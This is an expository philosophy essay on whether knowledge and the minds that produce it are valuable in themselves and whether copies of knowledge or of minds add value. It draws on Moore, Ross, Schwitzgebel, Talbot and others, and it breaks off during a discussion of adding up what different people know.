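# Whether knowledge and the minds that create it are valuable in themselves, and whether copies add value

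## What do "valuable in itself" and "copy" mean here?

Value theory, also called axiology, is the branch of philosophy that asks which things are good and how good they are. Many philosophers hold that knowledge is good for its own sake and not only because it is useful. Some also value the people, communities or processes that produce it. Either claim raises the question of whether two copies of something good are twice as good as one. Knowledge is unusually easy to copy, since a printer can run off another book and a teacher can pass on a proof. In thought experiments, at least, there can also be two copies of a whole mind.

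Duplicate minds also come up in cosmology. In *Repetition and Value in an Infinite Universe*, the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel (2023) argues that the universe is plausibly infinite and, if so, contains infinitely many near-duplicates of every person now alive. Whether repetition adds value would then affect how good the universe is as a whole.

One example runs through all of these questions. Ana, a mathematician, proves a theorem that nobody had proved before and writes the proof in her notebook. Four things might then happen:

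- (a) Someone photocopies the notebook.
- (b) A student works through the proof and comes to understand it.
- (c) Very far away, an exact copy of Ana lives the same life from beginning to end, including the afternoon of the proof. Neither Ana ever hears of the other.
- (d) A copy of Ana starts out with all her memories, the proof among them, and then goes to work on a different problem.

These are four different kinds of copying. After (a) there are two records but still only one person who knows the proof. After (b) two people know it, though the student is unlike Ana in nearly every other way and did not discover it. In (c) there are two of everything, including the notebook and the discovery. In (d) there are two mathematicians with the same past whose lives then diverge, which may eventually lead to a second theorem.

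### Good for its own sake

A thing has intrinsic value if it is valuable for its own sake, and instrumental value if it is valuable because of what it leads to. For example, it may be good that Ana's notebook exists because other mathematicians can read it. That may be good because an engineer will use the theorem to build a safer bridge, and fewer people will get hurt. Eventually there is no further reason to give, and one can only say that it is good that people are free of pain, or that they understand things. The value at the end of the chain is intrinsic. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intrinsic vs. Extrinsic Value* (2002) introduces the idea through a similar chain of questions. A thing can have both kinds of value. Nobody doubts that knowledge is useful, but people disagree about whether it has any value apart from its uses.

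Instrumental value does not add to the total value of the world. Suppose that A is good because it leads to B, B because it leads to C, and so on to Z, which is good for its own sake. According to the encyclopedia entry, all the value in this chain comes from Z, so skipping half the steps before it would leave the world just as good. A spare copy of the notebook may likewise be well worth making, because the original could burn, yet add no value of its own. Its usefulness as a backup is instrumental, so it doesn't count towards the copy's intrinsic value.

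Philosophers do not all use the word "intrinsic" in this way. In 1983, Christine Korsgaard proposed calling value for its own sake "final value" and keeping "intrinsic" for value that depends only on a thing's internal properties, such as its shape, and not on its owner or history. A thing can have final value without having intrinsic value in this sense. Shelly Kagan's example, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites, is the pen that Abraham Lincoln used to sign the Emancipation Proclamation. Perhaps the pen is good for its own sake, but if so, it is because of what Lincoln did with it, and a perfect replica would not share that history.

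This matters for copies because being the only one of its kind is also a relation to other things. If that relation can contribute to a thing's value for its own sake, making a duplicate can lower that value without changing the original's internal properties, which would be impossible if only those properties counted. The encyclopedia entry uses the traditional word "intrinsic" for value for its own sake and leaves open whether such value depends only on internal properties. The debate about knowledge concerns value in this broad sense.

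Being good for someone is also different from making the world better. Health is good for John even if he is a villain, but one might then deny that his health makes the world better, or even think it makes the world worse. In case (b), understanding the proof is plausibly good for the student, but this leaves open whether a world in which two people understand it is better, for that reason, than a world in which one does. The difference is more awkward in case (c), because the distant Ana's life is presumably as good for her as Ana's is for Ana, yet some philosophers doubt that the repetition makes the universe any better.

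### Two tests

G. E. Moore, one of the first philosophers to examine intrinsic value closely, suggested testing whether something has it by imagining that nothing else exists and asking whether the thing's existence would still be good. Things that are valuable only as means fail this test. A banknote, for example, would be worthless in a universe with nothing to buy. Moore used this isolation test to argue against hedonism, the theory that only pleasure is good for its own sake. He thought it absurd that a hedonist must prefer a world of pleasure alone to a world with very slightly less pleasure that also contains knowledge, love and the enjoyment of beauty.

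Moore pointed out that the test can mislead. In *The Subject-Matter of Ethics*, the opening chapter of his *Principia Ethica* (1903), he considers someone's awareness of a beautiful object. He thinks this awareness has great value, even though the object has little or no value when nobody is aware of it, and awareness as such is not worth much either, since people are aware of plenty of dull things. He concludes that one must not assume that the value of a whole equals the sum of the values of its parts, and he calls wholes for which the two differ "organic". So Ana's notebook might be worthless in isolation and still be part of something valuable, namely a reader understanding what is in it. On Moore's account, being part of that whole would not make the notebook itself more valuable, because the extra value would belong to the combination.

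The other common test is to add something to a world, or take it away, while holding the rest fixed. W. D. Ross used it to argue for the value of knowledge, and Schwitzgebel (2015), in *The Intrinsic Value of Self-Knowledge*, applies it to people's knowledge of their own characters and motives. He asks whether something valuable would be missing if people lost much of that knowledge but stayed exactly as happy. He also imagines a civilization on the far side of the galaxy with which humans will never interact, and finds that he wishes its members self-knowledge as well as happiness, even if they gain nothing by it. By contrast, he does not care how much iron is in a planet's core, apart from any effect on the inhabitants.

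Schwitzgebel admits that this test has two weaknesses. First, the imagined change is vague until one fills in details, and those details can mislead. Second, the verdict strictly shows only what the person imagining the change values. Someone else may look at the happy, ignorant aliens and think they lack nothing. He thinks this second difficulty underlies all inquiry into value.

His own theory of knowledge raises a further difficulty. On that theory, knowing that you are an extravert partly consists in accepting party invitations and not being surprised to enjoy yourself, so nobody can remove the knowledge and keep all of that. Much the same seems true of Ana. If she didn't understand the proof, she could not explain it to the student or notice a mistake in the photocopy.

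Addition is the more natural of the two tests for questions about copying. Moore held that if one instance of a kind of thing is good in itself, then every instance is. So considering each Ana in isolation would give the same answer twice, without showing how valuable the two are together. The addition test compares a world with one Ana to a world with two, where nobody ever learns anything from the second. But the second Ana brings her happiness and friendships as well as her theorem, so a person who finds the world with two better may be responding to those and not to the knowledge.

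### What there are two of

At least three things in Ana's story might have intrinsic value. One is her state of knowing, which is a fact about her mind. Another is recorded knowledge, the content of the notebook, which would still be there if Ana died and nobody ever opened it. The third is Ana herself, as a producer of new knowledge. A research community also produces new knowledge, as do evolution and some machines on certain views, so the general term is "knowledge-creating system". Someone can value any of these without valuing the others. For example, someone who values only states of knowing would see no added value in case (a), because the photocopy adds a record but no new state of knowing.

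According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Moore ascribed intrinsic value in different places to books, people's consciousness of things, and whole types of object. Ross allowed only facts to have it. Korsgaard had suggested that a gorgeously enameled frying pan might be good for its own sake. On Ross's view, any such value would belong to the fact that the pan plays a certain part in someone's life, rather than to the pan itself. Likewise, the notebook's value would lie in the fact that someone knows what it contains, and an unread photocopy would add no such fact.

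We can describe copies more exactly by distinguishing types from tokens. A type is a kind, and a token is one instance of it. If a library has three copies of *Middlemarch*, the novel is the type and the three books are its tokens. Ana's written proof is a type with one token in her notebook and, after (a), another on the photocopier tray. States of mind also have types and tokens. Knowing the proof is a type, and in case (b) Ana's mind and the student's each contain a token of it. In case (c) the type is Ana's whole life.

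If the type is what has value, then a new token does not create a new valuable thing, because the type already existed. Miles Tucker (2024), following Ross, argues that abstract things cannot have intrinsic value and that only things with a place in space and time, such as lives, can. On that account, a second token could have intrinsic value too. Neither position settles how much value a second token adds, since someone who values the type can still think it is better for having two tokens, and someone who values tokens can think the second is worth less than the first.

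An exact copy of a mind always goes through the same states as the original, and neither influences the other. The distant Ana in case (c) is an exact copy of Ana but is not Ana herself. Schwitzgebel notes that philosophers of personal identity typically refuse to treat a person and a duplicate on another planet as the same person, even if nobody could tell them apart. A diverging copy starts out identical and then has different experiences or thoughts, as in case (d).

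A statistically identical copy falls between these. It has the same probability of each possible future as the original but may not have the same actual future. Suppose chance partly determines when a mathematician sees the key step in a proof. Ana and her copy sit down on Tuesday morning in exactly the same state, each with a one-in-five chance of finding the proof that day, but only one finds it.

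### Four ways of counting

The simplest case for thinking about repetition is one in which nothing changes except the number. Schwitzgebel imagines a universe that begins in a Big Bang, runs its course and collapses. In one version nothing follows. In another, the whole history happens exactly once more, down to every thought that anyone has. In a third it repeats forever. No trace passes from one run to the next, so later runs can neither learn from earlier ones nor improve on them. (To head off the worry that two perfectly identical runs would really be one, he gives each a unique tag.) He then distinguishes four simple answers to the question of how the values compare. If one instance of some good thing is worth 10, they come out like this:

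| View | Value of two instances | As the instances multiply |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Linear | 20 | The total rises by 10 each time |
| Diminishing | More than 10, less than 20 | The total keeps rising, with or without a ceiling |
| Equal-value | 10 | The total stays at 10 |
| Loss | Less than 10 | The total gets worse, perhaps without limit |

Schwitzgebel defends the diminishing view, which covers a wide range of positions. Suppose the first instance is worth 10. If each new instance adds half as much as the one before, the total goes 10, 15, 17.5 and so on, and never reaches 20. If every instance after the first adds 5, the total grows without limit, and an endlessly repeating universe has infinite value, as it does on the linear view.

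People can also agree on a total but disagree about where the value is. Suppose one instance alone is worth 10 and two together are worth 15. The first may still be worth 10 and the second only 5. Each may now be worth 7.5, because neither is unique any longer. Or, following Moore, each may keep its full 10 while the pair as a whole is worth less than the sum. People tend to think of rare objects in the second way. Schwitzgebel remarks that if there were two *Mona Lisas*, each would presumably be less valuable, and that if there were a billion, no single one would be worth much. He asks whether this is because uniqueness is itself precious or only because we are used to pricing things by their scarcity.

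A person could also apply different views to different kinds of things. For example, they could hold the equal-value view about notebooks, so that the photocopy in (a) adds nothing, and the linear view about people, so that the distant Ana in (c) adds as much value as the first.

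## Is knowledge good for its own sake?

It makes sense to ask how much value a second instance of knowledge adds only if the first is valuable for its own sake. Several philosophers have argued that knowledge is valuable in this way, mostly by comparing imagined worlds. Others reply that we value knowledge only for what it does for us.

### Ross's two worlds

W. D. Ross, an Oxford philosopher best known for his theory of duty, thought that only a few kinds of thing are good in themselves. Ross (1930), in *The Right and the Good*, lists virtue, knowledge and, with certain limitations, pleasure. To support the place of knowledge on this list, he compares two states of the universe. Their inhabitants are equally virtuous and have equal pleasure, and the virtuous get the same share of it. But people in one of them understand the nature and laws of the universe far better than people in the other.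 Ross thinks nobody can doubt which is better. In steps:

1. Two worlds have the same virtue, the same pleasure and the same distribution of pleasure.
2. People in one world know much more than people in the other.
3. The world with more knowledge is better.
4. What the worlds have in common can't explain why one is better, so the extra knowledge must.
5. Therefore knowledge is good for its own sake.

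Ross gives both worlds equal pleasure so that the usefulness of knowledge does not affect the comparison. If physics makes one world happier by giving it safer bridges, the other must be just as happy through luck with its own bridges. He does not try to prove step 3. He thinks the only sound way to list what is good is to reflect directly on what we really think, so he has little to offer someone who reflects and finds the ignorant world just as good.

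Step 4 is weaker than it looks because both worlds are full of happy and virtuous people, so the extra value might belong to knowledge combined with happiness, and not to knowledge alone. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that Ross himself thought knowledge better than pleasure only so far as it fulfils a desire for knowledge, because that desire is virtuous. On this view, knowing her proof would be better than pleasure for Ana if she had wanted it for years, but knowing a fact she overheard on a bus might not be.

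### Moore's deceived man

G. E. Moore thought that knowledge gets its value from this kind of combination. In *The Ideal* (1903), the last chapter of *Principia Ethica*, he argues that the greatest goods are personal affection and the enjoyment of beauty, and asks whether it matters that the people and things we enjoy are real. He imagines someone who spends eternity enjoying splendid scenery and the company of admirable friends, none of which exists. The illusion is complete, so his false beliefs never disappoint him. Moore judges a universe containing only this man to be much worse than one in which everything he believes in is really there.

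Part of the difference is simply that the friends and the scenery are missing, and Moore agrees that the existence of admirable people is a great good in itself. To set this aside, he compares two people in a world where the beautiful things do exist. One only imagines them, without believing that they are real, and the other also believes in them. Moore finds the believer's situation much better, though the same things exist in both cases. Belief alone can't account for this, because the deceived man believes just as firmly. His argument comes to this:

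1. Enjoying something while truly believing that it is real is better than the same enjoyment with a false belief or none.
2. Neither the usefulness of true beliefs nor the existence of the thing enjoyed explains the whole difference.
3. So the truth of the belief adds value to the whole.

Moore says that knowledge has "little or no value by itself" but is an essential part of the highest goods. He could therefore agree with Ross about the two worlds but reject Ross's explanation. To separate their views, one has to imagine a mind that knows all the laws of physics but feels nothing about them and enjoys nothing else. Ross's view implies that this mind has at least some value, while Moore's allows that it has almost none. It is much harder to feel confident about the value of such a mind than about the value of Ross's happy, well-informed world, which is some evidence for Moore.

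On Moore's view, the value of another person's learning something also depends on what accompanies it. A student who loves the beauty of Ana's proof would add more value than one who follows it with indifference. Knowing which individual one is dealing with can matter too. Moore finds it less satisfactory to love qualities that are exactly like a real person's but are not hers than to love that person herself. So it would apparently be a loss if Ana's friend mistook her distant copy for Ana, even if he never noticed any difference.

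### Schwitzgebel on knowing yourself

Schwitzgebel argues that self-knowledge has value of its own, in reply to Quassim Cassam, who holds that it is valuable only for what it helps you get. Schwitzgebel imagines taking self-knowledge away while happiness stays the same. Something valuable would be missing, and it could not be happiness, so self-knowledge must be valuable in itself. This argument has the same form as Ross's.

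He adds an argument for readers who already value other kinds of knowledge. Suppose it is good in itself that people know what their friends and family care about. Each person is also one of the people closest to herself. It would be strange if knowing what the people close to her care about were good in itself except when that person is herself, so self-knowledge is good in itself too. A reader can resist this conclusion by rejecting the premise, but otherwise has to explain why self-knowledge is an exception.

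Another argument starts from his view, seen in the case of the extravert, that self-knowledge consists of abilities and tendencies. On this argument, these abilities are valuable in themselves because they are central to a rich life, so self-knowledge is too. But Cassam could accept this account of self-knowledge and still say that the abilities matter because they help people live well. The premise that they have intrinsic value is the point in dispute.

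A reader asked Schwitzgebel whether it would be better for torturers to know themselves if this didn't change the amount of torture. Schwitzgebel said yes, but the reader saw no improvement. Schwitzgebel was willing to add values up, so that removing a being with some pleasure and some self-knowledge makes the universe worse by roughly the sum of the two. Moore's theory of wholes is compatible with the reader's reaction, because it allows knowledge to improve a friendship without improving a torture chamber.

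### Sidgwick's denial

The utilitarian Henry Sidgwick thought that only desirable consciousness is ultimately good, and in the end he identified this with happiness. But he accepted that people care about truth itself. Someone may prefer a painful truth to a comforting fiction, and if that supposed truth turned out to be false, they would think their preference had been mistaken. So they wanted a relation between their mind and something outside it, not just the feeling of knowing. In *The Methods of Ethics* (first published in 1874), Sidgwick calls such relations "objective" and gives two reasons for denying that they are ultimately desirable.

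He first asks the reader to separate the relation from the consciousness that accompanies and results from it. When he does this himself, he finds nothing left that is worth wanting for its own sake. He then appeals to common opinion. People admire knowledge most when it has proved fruitful, and they complain of wasted effort when a line of research seems to lead nowhere. They tolerate apparently useless research partly because such work has often turned out to be useful later, and partly because curiosity is an innocent pleasure.

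Moore's answer to the first argument was that a part that is worthless alone can still make a whole better. So even if knowledge is worthless without enjoyment, it doesn't follow that all the value of enjoying what one knows comes from the enjoyment. Moore pointed out that the argument would also create a problem for hedonists. A pleasure that nobody was conscious of would seem worthless, yet hedonists do not conclude that the value lies in the consciousness and not in the pleasure. Sidgwick's test therefore counts against Ross's claim that knowledge is good by itself, but not against Moore's claim that it can make a whole better.

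People who reject Sidgwick's conclusion often appeal to Robert Nozick's experience machine, which would stimulate the user's brain to give the illusion of any activity. If only pleasure counts, a whole life on the machine could be ideal, which Nozick and many others find repellent. Hurka, in *Value Theory*, points out that people on the machine have mostly false beliefs about their situation and never achieve their goals. But they also have no real friends, so the example does not show how much of the loss is a loss of knowledge. Moore's comparison between the believer and the imaginer is better here because the two differ only in belief.

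Knowledge may instead be good for people because they want it. Hurka mentions that Freud, at the end of his life, refused painkillers to keep his mind clear for thinking. On a desire theory, clear thinking was better for Freud than comfort because he preferred it. The theory also implies that someone who sincerely wanted to spend life on the experience machine would be missing nothing, which many philosophers reject. It is consistent with Ross's view when applied to curious people, but not when applied to people who would rather not know.

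### Do we value knowledge only because it is useful?

A common explanation for the conviction behind Ross's step 3 is that knowledge has usually been useful. People who found out where the water was did better than people who didn't care. The habit of wanting to know things then lasted beyond the particular uses that gave rise to it, much as misers first value money for what it buys and come to love it for itself.

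C. A. Campbell gave a subtler account of this kind, based on what people like. We like some things for themselves and not only as means. When such a liking lasts a long time and fits well with our other likings, we call its object good for us. When we then find that other people share the liking, we call the object good for human beings. Eventually we drop the qualification and call it simply good, as if its goodness had nothing to do with us. Campbell thought this explained the value of knowledge and aesthetic experience, but not of moral virtue.

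Ross replied in a later lecture, *The Nature of Goodness* (1939). If "human beings like knowledge" summarizes what people have actually liked, then knowledge is good only when people like it, and ignorance would have been good at any time when they disliked knowledge. If the phrase instead refers to what people would like if they were as they should be, it assumes that some things deserve to be liked, which is what Campbell wanted to explain away. Ross adds that opinions about virtue have varied more than opinions about knowledge, so Campbell can't use disagreement against knowledge alone.

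The usefulness explanation still matters despite these replies. If people would have come to value knowledge whether or not it was good in itself, their valuing it is weaker evidence that it is. This is a real problem for Ross, who relies on reflection and offers no further proof, but it doesn't show that he is wrong. Parents' concern for their children also has an evolutionary explanation, and hardly anyone infers that children matter only as a means of passing on genes. A hedonist also can't easily use the explanation against knowledge alone, since an attraction to pleasure has been useful too. The hedonist's best answer is probably that anyone in pain can feel that it is bad, whereas nothing about knowing something is so plainly good. I find no equally direct argument that knowledge is good in itself.

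 Defenders of knowledge have to rely on comparisons like Ross's and Moore's.

The philosopher Kenneth Himma argues that information as such has no intrinsic value. He observes that when people call knowledge valuable for its own sake, they usually have in mind mathematics, science, literature, philosophy or ethics, all of which have brought people substantial benefits. Nobody thinks that knowing how many hairs are on a politician's head improves a person. He concludes that only fields with a record of usefulness seem valuable in themselves.

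Usefulness doesn't fully explain why some knowledge seems valuable in itself, though, because the most useful knowledge often doesn't seem the most valuable in that way. Few people value a train timetable for its own sake, however often they need one, while many admire discoveries about distant galaxies that nobody expects to use. A defender of knowledge can also account for Himma's pattern by arguing that general principles explain many things at once, which makes them useful and may also make them better to know. Himma's examples do count against the claim that every truth is worth knowing for its own sake, but Ross and Moore can make their case without that claim. Himma himself allows that intellectual activity may be intrinsically valuable for rational beings, even if the propositions they learn are not.

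Ross comes close to this view in *The Nature of Goodness*, where he suggests that the good may lie more in the thinking that leads someone to knowledge than in the knowledge itself, and that such thinking is better the more closely it follows the principles of logic. On this view, much of the value would lie in the afternoon Ana spent working out the proof, and less in her ability to recall it ten years later.

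### What does knowledge add to true belief?

Even if being right about something is good in itself, what is good might be true belief and not knowledge. In Plato's *Meno*, Socrates points out that a traveller with a true belief about the road to Larissa will get there just as well as one who knows the way. He suggests that knowledge is more valuable because it is "tied down" and so less likely to slip away. For example, the traveller who knows the road will keep going when it seems to turn in the wrong direction. This makes knowledge a better means of getting to Larissa, but it doesn't settle whether knowledge is better for its own sake.

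The problem is hardest for reliabilism, the view that knowledge is true belief produced by a reliable method, meaning one that usually yields true beliefs. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Value of Knowledge* sets out an objection by Linda Zagzebski, who compares beliefs to cups of coffee:

1. We want a reliable coffee machine because we want good coffee.
2. Once we have a good cup, it is no better for having come from a reliable machine than an equally good cup from an unreliable one.
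3. On the reliabilist view, methods of forming beliefs are like coffee machines, and true beliefs are like good coffee.
4. So a true belief is no better for having come from a reliable method.
5. If knowledge is only true belief from a reliable method, it is no better than true belief.

Philosophers call this the swamping problem, because the value of the true belief swamps any value that the method might have added. Jones (1997), in *Why Do We Value Knowledge?*, makes the same point about crossing a river. A ferry is a better way to cross than being shot from a cannon, but someone who has landed safely on the far bank is across the river either way. He argues that the problem arises for any theory on which justification matters only as a means to truth, including theories that emphasize evidence rather than reliable methods.

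J. Adam Carter and Benjamin Jarvis doubt the principle behind step 2. They argue that if reliability adds no value to good coffee, then by the same reasoning it adds none to bad coffee. With some further plausible premises, the same argument about beliefs would mean that justification never makes any belief better, whether true or false, which they find hard to accept. Other philosophers have challenged their reasoning, and a determined reliabilist could accept the conclusion.

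The coffee argument doesn't show that knowledge lacks intrinsic value. It assumes that true belief, like good coffee, is worth having, and everyone who knows something has a true belief. But if the argument succeeds, Ross's better-informed world may be better only because its people have more true beliefs. Ross would disagree, since he considered right opinion good but knowledge better.

### Knowledge as an achievement

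Zagzebski's own solution is to stop treating a belief as a product separate from its source. She suggests that knowing includes how the person came to believe the truth, just as the motive is part of what we judge when we judge an act. If Ana reached her belief through intellectual virtues such as care and honesty, and these are good in themselves, then her knowing can be better than a lucky guess with the same content. Wayne Riggs and John Greco hold a related view, that someone knows when she deserves credit for getting things right.

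Berit Brogaard thinks Zagzebski is too quick to abandon the idea that a good cause can make its product better. A true belief, like Lincoln's pen, could be more valuable for its own sake because of where it came from, even if the state of mind is no different in itself. Hurka finds another link between knowledge and achievement, which is that both involve a match between mind and world. A knower's beliefs fit the world, and someone who achieves a goal makes the world fit that goal.

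If the value of knowledge depends on achievement, the two kinds of copied mind in Ana's story differ. The distant Ana in case (c) works out the proof herself, so she deserves as much credit as the original. The copy in case (d) wakes up remembering an afternoon's work that she never did. She may know the theorem well, but it is less clear that she can take credit for discovering it, as she could for a proof she worked out after waking.

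However, people know many things for which they deserve little credit. A visitor who asks a stranger the way to the station and believes the answer knows where the station is, but most of the credit seems to belong to the stranger. Duncan Pritchard uses examples like this to argue that knowledge is not always an achievement. Jason Baehr thinks the credit theory gives us reason to deny that knowledge is more valuable than true belief. Someone who values achievement can accept these points, but should then say that the value lies in achievement rather than in knowledge itself, and that much knowledge is not an achievement.

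### Understanding instead

Jonathan Kvanvig and Pritchard both conclude that understanding is a better candidate for this special value than knowledge. For Kvanvig, understanding involves grasping how pieces of information fit together, and someone can know each piece without grasping that. According to the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemology* (2021), Pritchard holds that only understanding is a genuine intellectual achievement. He accepts that he must then explain why knowledge seemed specially valuable.

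Suppose Ana tells her brother that a theorem is true. He knows it's true because he rightly trusts her, but he couldn't say why it holds. A student who has worked through the proof can see why each step is needed and what would go wrong without it. Most people would probably think her understanding is better than his knowledge, even if neither of them ever uses the theorem. She had to understand the proof herself, even though someone else discovered it.

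This fits Ross's example well, since the people in his better world understand the universe better and don't just know more facts about it. His kind of comparison is still needed to judge whether understanding would be good if it brought no pleasure and had no use. Some philosophers think that understanding why something is true is just knowing the explanation. If so, Kvanvig and Pritchard have identified an especially valuable kind of knowledge rather than something distinct from knowledge.

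### No value without a knower

True belief, achievement and understanding all belong to someone. If only states or activities like these are good for their own sake, there is no such value where nobody knows anything. Ana's notebook, sitting in a drawer, would not be valuable in itself, but it would be useful because someone might read it. If everyone who could understand it died, it would lose that use too.

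Theories differ on what a knower has to be like. The wholes Moore considers most valuable require someone who can feel as well as know. Ross calls the search for knowledge an activity of the human spirit, but he judges it by logic and doesn't mention feeling.

Under this requirement, the photocopy in case (a) adds no intrinsic value, but the other copies still could, because the student, the distant Ana and the copy who has gone on to another problem all know the theorem. Ross says that a given piece of knowledge is equally good in oneself or in someone else, so knowing the theorem is no less good in the student than in Ana. This doesn't settle how much value the student's knowledge adds when Ana already knows the theorem.

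## Is it better to know more, or for more people to know the same thing?

If it is good in itself that Ana knows her theorem, her student can add to this good by learning the theorem too, so that two people know it, or by proving something new, so that they know two things between them. To compare these we need a way to add up knowledge, which is hard even for a single mind because some truths seem much better to know than others.

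### Trivial truths

Some truths seem better to know than others. Suppose someone spends the summer counting the grains of sand in each of a thousand buckets, while Ana proves one theorem. He learns a thousand truths that nobody knew before. If every truth were equally good to know, his summer would have produced a thousand times as much value as hers, which is hard to believe. In a lecture, Hurka (2024) draws a similar contrast between a fundamental scientific law, which he thinks well worth knowing for its own sake, and the number of blades of grass on a lawn.

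It isn't clear how many truths a person knows. Suppose Ana knows that her theorem is true. She can then work out that either it is true or Napoleon stated it first, that either it is true or Nelson stated it first, and so on indefinitely. Anyone who counts truths has to explain why these don't all count as further knowledge. A natural answer is that they add no information to what she already knew. But then what matters is how much information a truth adds, and the number of truths is only a rough guide to that.

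According to Hurka, many writers on knowledge find the most value in knowledge that applies across many places, times and objects, and that explains many other things the person knows. A scientist who knows an abstract physical law and uses it to explain many particular events has knowledge of this kind. Knowing the number of grains in a bucket has neither feature, since it concerns one bucket on one day and explains almost nothing.

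Explanation could be included in the sum by giving a person one point for each thing she knows, and a further point for each other thing she knows that it explains. (The numbers are only for illustration, and Hurka doesn't propose any.) Ben knows ten unrelated facts, such as the price of a particular coat and the number of stairs in a particular lighthouse. None of them explains any other, so he scores 10. Carla knows how long ten stones took to fall from ten different heights. She also knows Galileo's law that the distance a body falls from rest is proportional to the square of the time it has been falling. She gets 10 points for the ten times, 1 for the law and 10 for the times it explains, for a total of 21. The law added 11 points to her score, whereas an eleventh unrelated fact would add only 1 to Ben's.

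Suppose that Dina knows the law but has never timed a stone. The law explains nothing else that she knows, so she scores 1, while Ben scores 10. This seems wrong, presumably because the law is so general. Air resistance aside, it applies to everything that falls near the Earth's surface. For Dina's one law to be better than Ben's ten facts, its generality would have to be worth more than nine points. Hurka's account identifies the features that matter but doesn't settle how much each should count.

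A general fact can still be trivial. No lawn in history has had a trillion trillion blades of grass, but knowing this makes nobody much better off. Knowledge of particular people is a harder case for the measure. Schwitzgebel's argument about self-knowledge assumed that it is good to know what one's friends care about. This knowledge isn't trivial, because it explains a good deal of what they say and do. It would probably score well below the theory of gases, yet someone who would rather understand their friends than gases isn't necessarily making a mistake.

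If explanation matters, the same truth can also be worth more in one mind than in another. A student who memorizes Ana's theorem as an isolated statement gains 1 point on the simple scoring rule. A student who already knew ten results and sees that the theorem explains them all gains 11. So a second knower might add less or more value than the first because of how much the theorem explains to each of them, regardless of who learned it first.

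### Can enough small truths outweigh all human wisdom?

Giving important truths more weight does not prevent enough trivial ones from outweighing them. If a law is worth 11 points and a fact about sand is worth 1, twelve facts about sand are worth more than the law. Raising the law's value to a million points only increases the number of facts about sand needed to exceed it.

A similar problem arises in population ethics, which asks how the number of people affects the value of a world. If every life that is at least slightly good adds some value, then for any world of excellent lives there is a better one with a much larger population in which nobody's life is more than barely decent. Derek Parfit called this the repugnant conclusion.

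Talbot's *Repugnant Accuracy* (2019) is about the corresponding conclusion for belief, which Talbot credits Jennifer Carr with pointing out. It concerns credences, or degrees of confidence, which run from 0 for complete disbelief to 1 for certainty. If a coin has come up heads, a credence in heads above 0.5 is accurate, and more accurate the closer it is to 1. A credence below 0.5 is inaccurate, and 0.5 is neutral.

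Many epistemologists measure accuracy by the Brier score, which gives a credence of *c* in a truth a penalty of (1 − *c*)². To give accurate credences a positive value, we can subtract each penalty from 0.25, the penalty for a neutral credence of 0.5. Certainty about a truth is then worth 0.25, a credence of 0.51 is worth 0.0099, and a neutral credence is worth nothing. Someone who is certain of a thousand truths has a total of 250. Someone who is 51 per cent confident of each of 25,253 truths, and has no other opinions, has very slightly more.

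The result does not depend on these particular numbers. If accurate credences have positive value, and the value of a person's opinions is the sum of the values of her credences, then any finite set of excellent credences is worse than some larger finite set of barely accurate ones. Talbot compares certainty about all the wisdom that humanity will ever acquire with a vast number of barely accurate credences about whether there are particles at arbitrary points in space and time. He thinks the second is obviously not better, however many points it covers. Because the usefulness of wisdom might be influencing this judgment, he replaces the wisdom with elegant theorems that have no practical use, and he reaches the same verdict.

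Taking the average value of a person's credences instead of the total doesn't avoid the conclusion, because someone who is certain of a single truth and has no other opinions would then do as well as an omniscient being. Both have perfect averages. The same follows if the best possible score for a credence is zero and all other scores are negative. That view also implies that the person with one certainty does better than someone who is almost certain of every truth about how the world happens to be, because her tiny doubts add up to a large penalty. Saying that we can't compare two people's opinions unless they are about the same questions doesn't help either, because then we couldn't say that omniscience is better than knowing one thing.

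Another proposal is to raise the threshold, so that a credence in a truth has positive value only above, say, 0.9. Suppose its value is the credence minus 0.9. Each credence of 0.89 in a truth then subtracts 0.01 from the total. Being certain of a falsehood means having a credence of 0 in the corresponding truth, which subtracts 0.9. So acquiring 91 opinions that are very nearly right would be worse than becoming certain of one falsehood.

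More relevant to copying is the idea that credences have diminishing value, so that each one contributes less as the stock grows. Talbot, drawing on results that Gustaf Arrhenius proved about populations, argues that on this view it is sometimes better to add bad credences than good ones. For example, let the value of a person's opinions be the average value of her credences multiplied by a factor that grows with their number. The factor is 1 for one credence, 1.5 for two, 1.75 for three and 1.875 for four, and it never reaches 2. Barely accurate credences can then never add up to much. But suppose that someone has two credences worth 10 each, with a combined value of 10 × 1.5 = 15, and consider two ways of adding to them:

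- With two more credences worth 1 each, the average falls to 5.5 and the value to 5.5 × 1.875, or about 10.3.
- With one more credence worth −1, the average falls to 6.33 and the value to 6.33 × 1.75, or about 11.1.

Both additions make things worse, and the two good credences do more damage than the bad one.

Talbot's own solution is to distinguish interesting topics from boring ones. He argues that accurate credences about boring topics have either no value or infinitesimal value, so no number of them could be worth as much as one accurate credence about an interesting topic. On this view, no quantity of facts about particles can outweigh human wisdom. He points out that philosophers already had other reasons to think that some things are hardly worth knowing, such as the number of dust motes on a desk. Someone who regards omniscience as an ideal may prefer infinitesimal value to none,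 since otherwise an omniscient being would be no better off for knowing about the dust.

The repugnant conclusion returns if both people's opinions are about interesting topics. Talbot replies that there may not be enough interesting truths for this to happen, and that if there are, the conclusion is easier to accept when all of them are worth knowing. The boundary between interesting and boring is a more serious problem. Topics seem to shade gradually from fundamental physics to the sand in a bucket. If enough truths at each level could outweigh one truth at the level just above, then enough facts about sand could outweigh physics. This can be avoided only if, at some point, no number of truths can make up for losing one that is only slightly more interesting. Talbot leaves open whether the boundary is sharp or vague, and whether a topic's practical importance affects how interesting it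 is.

Richard Pettigrew, by contrast, accepts the repugnant conclusion about belief because he finds every way of avoiding it equally implausible. Talbot answers that Pettigrew didn't consider the distinction between interesting and boring topics. It would be intolerable to make the corresponding move in ethics and say that some people's excellent lives count for almost nothing, but neglecting a fact about dust wrongs nobody.

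### Adding up what different people know

In *Knowledge in a Social World* (1999), Alvin Goldman proposed evaluating social practices, from teaching to legal procedure, by how well they lead people to believe truths and avoid errors. He ranked true belief highest, then suspended judgment, then false belief. According to Fallis's *Epistemic Value Theory and Information Ethics* (2004), Goldman implicitly gave equal weight to having true beliefs and avoiding false ones, and suggested measuring a community's knowledge by averaging over its members.

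On one scale with equal weights, a true belief scores 1, suspended judgment 0 and a false belief −1. Before the student has any opinion about Ana's theorem, Ana scores 1 and the student 0, so the total is 1 and the average is ½. After the student learns it, both score 1, so the total rises to 2 and the average to 1. If the student instead misunderstands the lesson and comes to believe the theorem is false, she scores −1, and the total and the average both fall to 0.

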